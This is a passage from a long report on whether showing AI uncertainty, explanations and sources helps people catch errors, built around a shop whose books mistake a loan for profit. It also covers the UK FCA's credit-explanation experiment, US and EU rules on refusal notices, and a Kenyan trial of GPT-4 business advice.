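|---|---|---|
| A sale | $7,000 to $13,000 | $500 short to $5,500 in hand |
| A loan | $3,000 short to $3,000 in hand | $4,500 to $10,500 short |

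## Experiments on showing uncertainty to users

Showing an owner two cash forecasts instead of one helps only if the owner then acts differently. Since 2023, researchers have tested how people respond when an AI hedges, gives a percentage, highlights doubtful words, links to its sources or names a specific doubt. Most participants were US adults answering trivia or medical questions. None read business accounts, although a UK experiment on explaining credit decisions, covered in the next section, comes closer. Most participants could also look up the answer, but the shop's owner can't find out what the $40,000 was by searching the web.

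A signal of doubt should stop people following wrong answers, but it can also stop them following right ones. If it does both equally, it has only made them more suspicious. Suspicion helped in several of these experiments because the AI was wrong half the time, but it would help much less with a tool that is usually right.

### Hedging phrases

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 US crowdworkers answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four. In one of these three groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The third group saw no hedges.

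| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference compared with no hedges. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy rose because people followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. The group without AI did at least as well as any other, probably because its members searched the web for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for people who saw the AI's answers without hedges.

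The hedges appeared at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, people were right about as often on hedged answers (76%) as on unhedged ones (74%). Their gain over the group without hedges therefore seems to have come from taking more care with every answer. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, people taking the same care would have caught far fewer errors and risked rejecting many more right answers.

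The evidence that first-person hedges work better is also weaker than the table suggests. In the impersonal group, people agreed with 71% of hedged answers and 85% of unhedged ones, a significant gap. In the first-person group, the gap was smaller (73% and 80%) and could be chance. This may be because an impersonal hedge on some answers makes the others look safer. If so, a tool that sometimes hedges but misses the loan could leave the shop's owner more confident in the false profit than a tool that never hedges.

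Microsoft's design guidance cites this experiment and suggests first-person phrases such as "I am 60% confident that", although the experiment tested only hedges in words, not percentages. Microsoft also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises companies to test them on their actual users.

### When a hedge costs a right answer

Some hedges lead people to reject almost every answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of an AI's answers when they were worded "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when they were worded "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% when they were worded "I'm sure it's". They relied on 68% of answers worded "I'm fairly sure it's", well above the figure for "pretty sure", although most people would struggle to say which phrase is stronger. All the percentages are multiples of four, so there were probably only about 25 judgments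 per phrase, too few to show which of two similar wordings people rely on more.

Suppose an AI adds "I'm not sure" to 100 answers, and 80 of them are right. People who reject 96% of these answers will avoid about 19 wrong ones but also reject about 77 right ones.

The 4% is hard to reconcile with the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which people still agreed with more than 70% of hedged answers. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) describes a task similar to the one behind the 4%. Participants saw a hard geography question and the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", but not the answer, and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. They had nothing else to go on, so the opening words could determine their choice. Kim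 and colleagues' participants read a full answer with supporting details, which may have persuaded them despite the hedge. An owner reading about the shop's profit also sees a full answer, so a mild hedge may have little effect.

Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of three languages and tested each person in that language and in English. People relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues then combined these rates with the share of each model's strongly worded answers that were wrong on a separate set of exam questions:

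overreliance risk = share of confident answers people rely on × share of confident answers that are wrong

For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, this gives 7.5% in English (66.3% × 11.3%) and 11.7% in Japanese (78.9% × 14.9%). The formula assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, which was necessarily true in this task because nobody saw the answers. In real use, people would catch some absurd answers, but a false profit of $40,000 looks plausible.

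The models hedged more in Japanese than in English, but speakers were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese. A company therefore can't translate its English hedges and expect them to work equally well. People also tend to rely more on answers that don't mention certainty than on answers that express strong certainty, so an owner will probably assume that an answer without a warning is a confident one.

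Too much hedging can drive people away. In the 2024 experiment, first-person hedges lowered people's stated willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people who distrust a machine because of past errors may ignore its accurate recommendations or stop using it. An owner who gives up on a cautious tool may switch to one that never expresses doubt.

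### Explanations and sources

Most AI answers come with an explanation, and many come with links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately. Each of 308 US adults answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. Some of the AI's answers were a single sentence, while others came with an explanation, three links or both.

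| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible, and people followed them more often than right ones when answers came without explanations or sources. Adding explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Adding sources, as a safeguard should, raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

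An explanation tool can't leave out the explanation, but these figures give a rough idea of the harm it can do. Compared with showing sources alone, adding an explanation led people to follow 6.5 percentage points more of the right answers and 8.7 points more of the wrong ones. If following a wrong answer is as harmful as rejecting a right one, the explanation is worth adding when the AI is right more than 57% of the time. If following a wrong answer is ten times as harmful, as in the shop's hiring decision, the AI has to be right more than 93% of the time. This assumes that people would react the same way to a more accurate AI, which the experiment didn't test.

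Explanations also made people less likely to ask questions. When the AI gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of people's responses included a follow-up question if the answer had no explanation, compared with 28% if it had one. In the shop's case, a question such as "Where did the extra sales come from?" might uncover the loan.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link to a source, and only 45 clicked on all four occasions when they had links. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them. The links may explain only part of this difference, because more careful people may be more likely to click. Even people who clicked usually answered incorrectly when the AI was wrong, although the linked pages were real, relevant and generally accurate.

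People's own accounts of their checking are also unreliable. In the 2024 experiment, people reported basing their answer on the linked sources for between 64% and 72% of questions but clicked a link on only 31% to 35%. Some may have judged the sources by their titles. Sources can also reassure people who never read them. In the 2025 experiment, adding links to a bare wrong answer raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7.

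### Percentages and highlighted words

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of displaying a model's uncertainty. Its 192 US participants, most of them graduates, answered eight hard medical questions with an AI that was wrong on half of them. One group saw a single uncertainty percentage for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the reasoning with a percentage for each step. A third saw red shading on words to which the model had assigned a low probability, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information. All four groups had links and a search panel.

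| Display | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| One percentage | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| Percentage for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% |

None of the displays made people more accurate. People who saw a single percentage followed fewer of the AI's right answers and more of its wrong ones, though these differences could be due to chance. Highlighting raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, perhaps because the many unmarked words looked safe.

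People who saw the diagram clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without any display, and they also searched the web less often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking outside sources. An owner could do the same with a neat breakdown of how the tool reached the false $40,000 profit.

For the percentages, Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used the model's own uncalibrated estimates, to reflect what current products might show. Better-calibrated percentages might help more, so the experiment is stronger evidence against showing whatever figure a model produces than against showing percentages in general.

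Findings conflict on the effects of highlighting uncertain passages. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which highlighting reduced overreliance but also made people reject more right answers. The choice of what to highlight may matter, because a word can be improbable even when the fact it expresses isn't in doubt.

Warren and colleagues also ran a much larger experiment, in which 5,151 US adults each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or a drug dose. Some screenshots carried a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or sources with cautious or confident wording. People then rated the answer and the chatbot.

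A low-confidence signal had little effect on people's ratings of an answer's accuracy. On a five-point scale, high-confidence answers averaged 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62. The wrong answers, which included advice to water a snake plant every day and a starting drug dose five times too high, still scored above the middle of the scale.

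When people learned whether the answer was right, the differences between the types of indicator disappeared. Trust fell especially sharply when a high-confidence answer proved wrong. However, Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling, and participants in this experiment rated a screenshot, so it doesn't show whether they would have acted on the answers.

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users and found that they disagreed about what "85% confident" means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source. Some switched between meanings during the same interview. One participant assumed that an AI that was "very confident" had already double-checked its answer. A business owner who assumes this has little reason to check the answer against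 the bank statement.

Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because they seemed more exact. In the large experiment, however, people who saw percentages trusted the chatbot less at first than those who saw labels. Users' preferences are therefore a weak guide to which signal will help them.

### Doubts that say what to check

People may be less likely to follow a wrong answer when its explanation visibly contradicts itself. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 wrong explanations did so. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People followed the self-contradictory answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the other wrong answers with explanations. The contradictions were accidental and appeared in only three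 questions, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap.

Most people followed the contradictory answers even with the numbers in front of them. An owner who sees a $40,000 profit displayed beside a $40,000 deposit from a bank may therefore not connect the two, so the tool needs to point out the possible problem.

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a system of the same name that lists the most doubtful points in a long AI answer in order of priority, with a note on what might be wrong with each and how to check it. Eighteen regular AI users aged 18 to 26 tried both U-Lens and a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. They read AI-written biographies or explanations of events and science, and could make up to five checks before handing the text to an imaginary teammate.

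| Result | Labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on statements without errors, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the handover note, out of five | 2.75 | 3.59 |

The difference in correct judgments could be due to chance, but the other three differences are statistically significant. U-Lens clearly helped people choose what to check, but it may not have made them better at judging what they found. Thirteen of the 18 participants said U-Lens drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct.

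These results seem to conflict with those of Villavicencio and colleagues, who found that more detailed displays didn't help and could discourage checking. One likely reason is that U-Lens names a possible error and suggests what to do about it, whereas a red word or a percentage leaves the reader to work that out. The tasks also differed. Participants using U-Lens had to make five checks, so the experiment can't show whether they would have checked anything by choice. Almost every check they made with U-Lens was on a real error, so the experiment also shows little about people wrongly rejecting correct statements.

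U-Lens also had drawbacks. Eight participants found its notes too long or repetitive. Six worried that it fragmented their reading, and one admitted to not reading the unmarked parts very carefully. An owner who is shown one well-explained doubt about the loan might likewise pay less attention to a missing supplier bill.

### Signals for someone who cannot check

Putting a warning on every answer doesn't help the owner tell which ones are more likely to be wrong. The tool in the previous section got 20 of 100 answers wrong. If it puts a warning on only the 25 answers with the lowest confidence, an answer with a warning has a 56% chance of being wrong and an answer without one has an 8% chance. If it puts the same warning on all 100, the owner knows only that each has a 20% chance of being wrong.

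Such a warning may still make people more careful in general, as the random hedges in the 2024 experiment did. Someone who can search the web may then spend a couple of minutes checking each answer. A vague hedge is harder on the people who are least able to check, such as the shop's owner, who has to pay an accountant, put off the decision or take the risk.

A source link helps only someone who opens the source, understands it and notices a conflict with the answer. Most participants in the 2025 experiment didn't open the links, even though many led to ordinary web pages. A link from the shop's profit to its ledger would be worse, because the misbooked entry appears to confirm the answer. A link to the bank's record of the deposit could help if it shows the lender's name, which an owner can recognise without knowing accounting.

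### Three versions of one message

Suppose the shop's owner asks, "Did I make a profit this year?" The tool could answer in any of these ways:

**A general disclaimer**

> You made a profit of $40,000 this year. AI can make mistakes, so check important information.

**A percentage**

> You made a profit of $40,000 this year. Confidence: 85%.

**A specific doubt**

> Your books show a profit of $40,000 this year, but this could be wrong. They count $40,000 received in March as sales, and that money may have been a loan. Your bank statement should show who sent it. If it was a loan, you made no profit this year. If it was payment for sales, the profit stands.

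None of these experiments tested the general disclaimer. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about an AI's limitations reduced excessive trust, so a general disclaimer may have some effect. But many of Villavicencio and colleagues' own participants already knew that AI makes mistakes, and the group with no uncertainty display still followed 52% of the wrong answers. The disclaimer also doesn't identify what the owner should check, and its wording would be the same even if the $40,000 were a real sale. The later section on MyCity, Air Canada and DoNotPay covers how disclaimers worked in public use.

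A percentage could be useful if it were calibrated and the owner knew how to apply it. A 15% chance of error is too high for the hiring decision, so it would be worth paying an accountant to check first. But an owner is unlikely to reach that conclusion, and might think the 85% refers to the arithmetic or that the AI has already checked the books. The experiments by Villavicencio and colleagues and by Warren and colleagues give little reason to expect that a bare percentage would prevent the mistake.

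Showing users a specific doubt has the most promising evidence, from U-Lens and the contradictory explanations, but all of it is indirect. No experiment has tested such a message on business owners, so preferring it is a design inference. Most owners will presumably remember whether they borrowed $40,000 in March, even if they can't read a balance sheet. If the money was a sale, a quick look at the bank statement should confirm it, and the owner can still act on the true profit. A disclaimer or a percentage would leave the owner with a doubt that is much harder to resolve.

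The message works only if the tool detects the deposit and the owner answers correctly. An owner whose lender called the money a "business advance" might honestly reply that it isn't a loan. "Do you have to pay any of it back?" would probably be a safer question, though it is also untested. The tool should ask only about amounts that could change a decision, because questions about every deposit would soon be as easy to ignore as a disclaimer.

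Researchers could test the three messages by showing them at random to owners reading a set of accounts. Some sets should contain a misbooked loan and others a genuine $40,000 sale, because if every set contained a misbooked loan, a message that made owners reject every profit figure would get a perfect score.

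## The UK experiment on explaining credit decisions

Owners also ask AI whether a bank would lend to them, and those who are refused want to know why. In February 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, published an experiment on how well people can judge such refusals. The researchers mixed correct and incorrect decisions and counted how many errors people caught. The participants were members of the public reading about credit card applications, so the results probably apply better to sole traders than to companies with several years of accounts.

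### How a lender decides

A lender wants to know how likely a business is to miss its payments, so it usually looks at how the business, and often its owner, repaid earlier debts. It also calculates the debt service coverage ratio, which many lenders want to be at least about 1.25, and may read the firm's bank transactions through a data link. Some lenders feed this information into a formula or a machine learning model that produces a credit score, and refuse anyone below a cutoff. Others have a person read the file, and many do both.

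An explanation tool that answers "Would a bank lend to me?" has to estimate the decision, because it can read the owner's books but normally can't see the credit agency's file or the lender's cutoff and formula. The tool and the lender may even calculate different coverage ratios. Suppose the owner of the shop with the misbooked loan wants to borrow $30,000 over five years to pay for the assistant. Ignoring interest, that adds $6,000 a year to the existing $32,000 of repayments. A tool that uses the uncorrected books and leaves out the new repayments gets 1.25 ($40,000 / $32,000). A lender that accepts the books but counts the new repayments gets 1.05 ($40,000 / $38,000). A lender that reads the bank statement and recognises the $40,000 as a loan gets 0.

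The tool can still usefully warn an owner that a ratio looks too low. But if the lender refuses credit, any reason the tool gives is a guess.

### Five applications and four explanations

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 8,860 UK adults recruited online. Each participant saw five invented credit card applications and imagined being the applicant. The instructions told participants to treat the applicant's profile as true and warned them that the lender's algorithm could make mistakes. They then read a message from the lender and accepted the decision, challenged it or said they didn't know. They earned money for every correct answer.

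The researchers had built a simple algorithm from real credit files to predict whether someone would miss a payment in the next 12 months. Two of the five decisions were right: one approval and one refusal. The other three were wrong refusals:

- The lender's data showed a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have.
- The algorithm refused an applicant because of a single debt collection account and gave no weight to an income of £180,000.
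- The algorithm refused an applicant who had one late payment and was using 80% of the credit limit, without considering an income of £280,000.

Participants could spot the first error by comparing the lender's message with the profile. The other two were flaws in the algorithm's logic, which participants could spot only by using their own judgment.

Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation, chosen at random:

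- A data list showed all six pieces of information available to the algorithm, including any it hadn't used, with the source of each and the average for past applicants.
- A factor list showed only the information the algorithm had used, how important it was, and whether it helped or hurt the application.
- A combined explanation added the sources and averages to the factor list.
- The fullest version also gave the exact rule, such as refusing anyone with a debt collection account in the past 24 months.

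### Results by type of error

The data list column gives the share of people who judged each decision correctly. The other columns show how many percentage points higher or lower that share was with each other explanation.

| Decision | Data list | Factor list | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Right approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Right refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
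| Wrong refusal: wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Wrong refusal: one fact outweighed the rest | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Wrong refusal: relevant fact ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

The explanations made no significant difference when the decision was right. When the algorithm's logic was flawed, people did best with the data list, which told them least about how the algorithm worked. The exact rule did the most harm. Of the people who saw the combined explanation, 71% challenged the refusal based on one debt collection account, compared with 59% of those who also saw the rule.

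People who saw the data list were slightly less likely to challenge a refusal based on wrong data, at 92% compared with about 95% for the factor list and the combined explanation before adjusting for age and sex. They also needed the right reason, because the lender's message said that it would reconsider only if the applicant gave a valid one. *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports that, among those who challenged this refusal, 69% of people shown the data list picked the right reason from a set of options, compared with 80% of people shown the factor list. About 64% of everyone who saw the data list therefore both challenged the refusal and gave the right reason, compared with 76% of those who saw the factor list. For the ignored income, the data list did better, at 31% compared with 16% for the factor list.

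The best explanation therefore depends on which errors are common. If the two kinds of flawed logic were equally frequent, wrong data would have to cause roughly four in five wrong refusals for the factor list to lead people to challenge more of them. That could well be true for small firms with untidy books, but nobody seems to have measured the proportion.

The overall scores also depend on the choice of applications. The one right refusal was easy to recognise, because the applicant had four debt collection accounts and was using 96% of their credit limit. Two of the three wrong refusals went to people with very high incomes, so someone who ignored the explanation and challenged any refusal of a high earner would have done well. The experiment therefore can't show how often the data list would lead people to challenge a refusal that looked unfair but was right.

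Whether a decision counted as right also depended on the researchers' own predictions of missed payments. Belton and colleagues acknowledge that real lenders set their own criteria and that the risk of missed payments is probably only one of them. A cautious lender might also have refused the applicant with the £280,000 income.

### Why more information may have hurt

The researchers had not expected this pattern, according to the FCA's web page introducing the experiment, *Credit where credit is due*. Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses.

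The first is that an error is harder to spot when there is more to read. In the wrong-data case, the data list had six rows, while the factor list had only one. This fits a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which extra information made it harder for people to notice a model's mistakes. But the factor list's single row was also the wrong one, and the lender's message labelled it "most important". People may have caught the error because of that label. In that case, a long explanation could work just as well if it highlighted the right entry.

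The second hypothesis is that people who see the algorithm's logic check whether the lender followed it and forget to ask whether it makes sense. If the rule is to refuse anyone with a debt collection account and the applicant has one, the refusal looks correct. This hypothesis has better support because the only difference between the last two explanations was that one included the rule, and adding it made people worse at catching all three errors. Belton and colleagues still call their hypotheses speculative, since they didn't design the experiment to test how people process the information.

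An explanation tool that shows its calculations could cause the same problem. An owner who sees "$40,000 ÷ $32,000 = 1.25" can confirm the division without ever asking whether the shop earned the $40,000.

Belton and colleagues also point out that they tested one financial product, a few invented cases and explanations in tables. Charts or a more complex algorithm might have produced different results. Every group received some explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the four was better than none. The researchers add that their note doesn't set expectations for firms.

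### Feeling informed and catching errors

People who saw more of the algorithm's workings were happier with the explanation. Of those shown the data list, 62% agreed that they had enough information, compared with between 74% and 78% for the other three versions. The highest figure was for the version with the rule, which led to the worst judgments. Confidence was also lower with the data list, at 72%, than with the others, at between 76% and 78%. In all four groups, more than 90% of people found the information helpful.

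For the confidence question, participants reported how confident they would feel disagreeing with the algorithm if they thought it was wrong. Someone could truthfully say "very confident" and still rarely notice when it was wrong, so the answers don't prove that people overestimated their judgment. But they do show that a lender using a survey to choose between these explanations would probably have picked one of the less effective ones.

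A comprehension quiz could also have misled the lender. When the researchers asked which change would most help an application, 67% of people with the data list answered correctly, compared with 83% to 85% of the others. The others better understood which factors influenced the algorithm's decisions, but they were worse at noticing when it relied on the wrong ones.

Software companies often ask users whether an answer was clear or helpful, as Intuit does with the thumbs-up button in QuickBooks. An owner might well press it after reading a clear explanation of a false $40,000 profit. Only a test with planted errors would show whether the explanation helps owners catch them. The FCA experiment suggests that the test should include several kinds of error, because an explanation that helps people notice a wrong figure may make it harder for them to notice a bad rule.

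### What a US lender must tell a refused business

In the US, a refused business has a legal right to learn the reasons. The right comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the detailed rules under it, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains. The lender's duties depend mainly on the firm's revenue in its previous financial year:

| | $1 million or less | More than $1 million |
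|---|---|---|
| When the lender must notify the owner | Within 30 days of receiving a complete application | Within a reasonable time |
| How it can do so | By speech or in writing | By speech or in writing |
| How the owner gets the reasons | With the refusal, or on request if the lender has explained this right | In writing, if the owner asks in writing within 60 days |

For smaller firms, the lender may explain the right to a statement of reasons when the owner applies instead of when it refuses. An owner could get a refusal by phone, with no reasons, weeks after signing a form that mentioned the right to ask for them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action Notice Requirements for Business Credit Applicants* presents the early explanation and the spoken refusal as flexibility for lenders, since consumers must get their refusals in writing. For larger firms, the rule quoted in BankersOnline's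 *Denying large commercial applicant* explicitly requires a written request for reasons within 60 days. The shop counts as a smaller firm whether its sales were $480,000 or $520,000.

The rules for smaller firms apply to start-ups, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on refusal notices. When an owner applies as a sole proprietor, the rules depend on the revenue of the business. The rules for larger firms apply to trade credit, such as a supplier letting a shop pay for stock later, whatever the shop's size. A lender can also treat every business as it would a consumer. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *ECOA and FCRA Adverse Action Notice Overview* (2025), a consumer notice must include the lender's name and address, its main regulator, a statement about discrimination, and either the specific reasons for the decision or a statement of the right to ask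 for them.

The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. A lender that used a scoring system can't leave out a main reason for the refusal, even when the applicant may not see how it relates to credit. The lender also can't just say that it used a credit report. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the CFPB says a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without stating that the period was too short. By the same logic, the shop's notice might need to include little more than "debt service coverage", without the ratio, the cutoff or any other figures. Such a notice would be less detailed than the factor list in the FCA experiment, which helped people catch wrong data partly because it showed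 the lender's figure. US rules don't seem to require lenders to show that figure.

### Which guidance on AI refusals still applies

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on credit refusals made with AI, both withdrawn on 12 May 2025. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, Circular 2022-03 held that a lender can't excuse itself by claiming that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) barred lenders from picking reasons off a sample checklist when those reasons weren't accurate or specific.

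Lenders' duties changed less than this suggests. The withdrawal notice covered 67 documents and didn't dispute the content of any of them, according to *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), a summary by the National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group. Regulation B and its commentary remain in force, and the Federal Reserve publishes a version of the commentary, amended in July 2026, that still includes the section on refusal notices. The commentary makes no exception for AI. A lender that can't tell which factors its model scored can't accurately disclose them, so the main point of the first circular arguably still follows from the commentary.

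The CFPB may also have issued a newer circular. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that Circular 2026-03, issued on 5 May 2026, requires lenders to give specific and accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. The circular doesn't appear to be on the CFPB's own site, and its number and content are so close to those of Circular 2022-03 that the report may be a mix-up. Until the CFPB confirms it, lenders and owners should rely on the regulation and the commentary.

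The CFPB changed Regulation B in 2026 but left the rules on refusal notices as they were. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July. The most important removes the "effects test", under which a lending policy could count as discriminatory because of its results. Rouzer's (2026) *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, reports that two organisations sued over the changes on 29 October. The Center is representing them.

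Colorado will go further than Regulation B in one respect. From 1 January 2027, banks there must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct it, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This may not cover business loans. In the FCA experiment, the data list also included information that the algorithm hadn't used, which may be what reminded people of the ignored income. A list of only the data used would probably help people more with spotting wrong data than with spotting bad logic.

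### Companies and sole traders under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use only when the AI evaluates the creditworthiness of "natural persons", meaning human beings. A model that scores a limited company is not covered. A sole trader and their business are legally the same person, so a model that scores a sole trader should be covered, and the wording makes no exception for business borrowing. A model that scores a company's director personally, for example because the director guarantees the loan, would probably be covered too.

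For high-risk systems, the Act requires risk management, good-quality data, human oversight and adequate accuracy. It also gives people the right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision that seriously harms them, and of the main elements of that decision. The high-risk requirements were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk list, so in practice it will presumably be delayed too.

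Two shops with identical accounts could therefore have different rights if one is a company and the other a sole trader. The category can also include AI that lenders don't use. A bookkeeping assistant might fall within it if its maker promotes it as a way for sole traders to check their creditworthiness, though a tool that only calculates a coverage ratio seems less likely to.

### The shop's refusal, worded two ways

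Suppose the shop's owner applies for the $30,000 loan. The lender reads the bank statements, recognises the $40,000 deposit as a loan and refuses. It could send either of these messages:

**A vague reason**

> We cannot approve your application. Reason: insufficient cash flow.

**A specific reason**

> We cannot approve your application because your business did not earn enough cash to cover its loan payments. We counted $0 earned from operations last year and $38,000 a year in loan payments, including $6,000 on the loan you asked for. We did not count $40,000 received in March as earnings because your bank statement lists a lender as the sender. If a customer paid you this money, you can send us the invoice and we will look again.

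The vague reason is true, and a lender could argue that it meets Regulation B. But it will make little sense to the owner, whose books show a $40,000 profit and $8,000 more in the bank. If the owner asks an explanation tool what went wrong, the tool will read the same books and find a ratio of 1.25. It may then suggest that the lender wants a longer trading history. The owner might then apply to another lender and get the same answer.

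The specific reason gives the owner a figure that conflicts with the books and identifies the deposit that explains the difference. If the deposit came from a real sale, the lender has made a mistake, and the owner can prove it with one document. If the deposit was a loan, the owner learns that last year's reported profit was wrong, which matters more than the refusal.

The owner may still challenge a refusal that was right. Participants in the FCA experiment caught wrong data by comparing the lender's message with a profile they had to treat as true. An owner who treats the books as true will see $40,000 in one place and $0 in the other. The last sentence of the specific message reduces this risk because the owner will look for an invoice and not find one.

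An explanation tool could use the refusal in a similar way. When an owner reports a refusal, the tool should ask for the lender's reasons and figures before offering its own, and remind a US owner that they may have only 60 days to request them. It can then compare the lender's figures with the ledger, as it would with a bank statement. Here, the $40,000 gap would lead it to the misbooked loan that it had missed when checking the books alone.

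## The Kenyan trial of AI advice for business owners

An owner who learns that the shop earned nothing last year will probably ask what to do about it. The best evidence on what happens when owners take an AI's advice comes from a randomised trial in Kenya, reported by Otis, Clarke and colleagues in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (*Management Science*). In 2023 they offered an AI adviser to about half of 640 small business owners and tracked everyone's revenue and profit. They found no detectable effect on average, but owners who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%.

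The adviser never received anyone's accounts, so the trial shows nothing about how well AI explains figures. It does show what real owners did with general advice, which none of the experiments in the earlier sections could show.

### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited owners through Facebook advertisements that didn't mention AI. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. The owners ran poultry farms, food stalls, clothes shops and cybercafes, and most made a monthly profit of about $15 to $340.

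Owners who choose to use AI may be more ambitious or better educated than those who don't, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of these traits. The researchers therefore chose at random who got the adviser. They made the selection separately for men and women and for owners with similar earlier results, so that strong businesses would be split evenly between owners with the adviser and those without it.

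The 322 owners in the AI group could message an assistant on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model that was new at the time. The researchers instructed it to offer three to five easy strategies per question, and an owner could type a number to hear more about one of them. They also told owners that the advice might be wrong or unhelpful and that they should think carefully about what to act on. About one in eight owners never used the assistant, but the researchers still counted them in the AI group, so the results measure the effect of offering it.

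The other 318 owners got links to standard business guides from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. Both groups were given some help so that owners in the AI group wouldn't report better results just because they had received something. Hardly anyone reads such guides, and only one owner in the trial mentioned them when describing changes to the business.

In four surveys over the next two months, the researchers asked owners for their revenue and profit in the past week and month. They combined the answers into a single index.

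### Results by earlier performance

The researchers had registered a plan to compare owners whose earlier results were below the median with those above it. These estimates come from the revised 2024 version of Otis and colleagues' paper. A standard deviation measures how much results vary between owners.

| Owners | Effect, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Rough change in revenue or profit |
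|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | Could be zero |
| Below the median before | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 8% lower |
| Above the median before | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | 15% higher |

On the same scale, the weaker owners' loss could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 13%, and the stronger owners' result anywhere from a 2% loss to a 30% gain. The loss is therefore better established than the gain, and only the loss remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running several tests. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published article, accordingly says that stronger owners "may have benefited". *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' 2026 article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports the benefit without the "may".

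Luck can't easily explain the pattern, because although businesses often recover after a bad quarter, this would have happened in both groups. But the strength of the result depends on the scale used. The registered plan also included versions of the index that worked roughly like percentage changes, and these gave weaker results. The researchers set them aside because they are too sensitive to owners reporting zero sales. That objection is reasonable, but the finding would be more convincing if it didn't depend on the scale.

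### Why the weaker owners lost money

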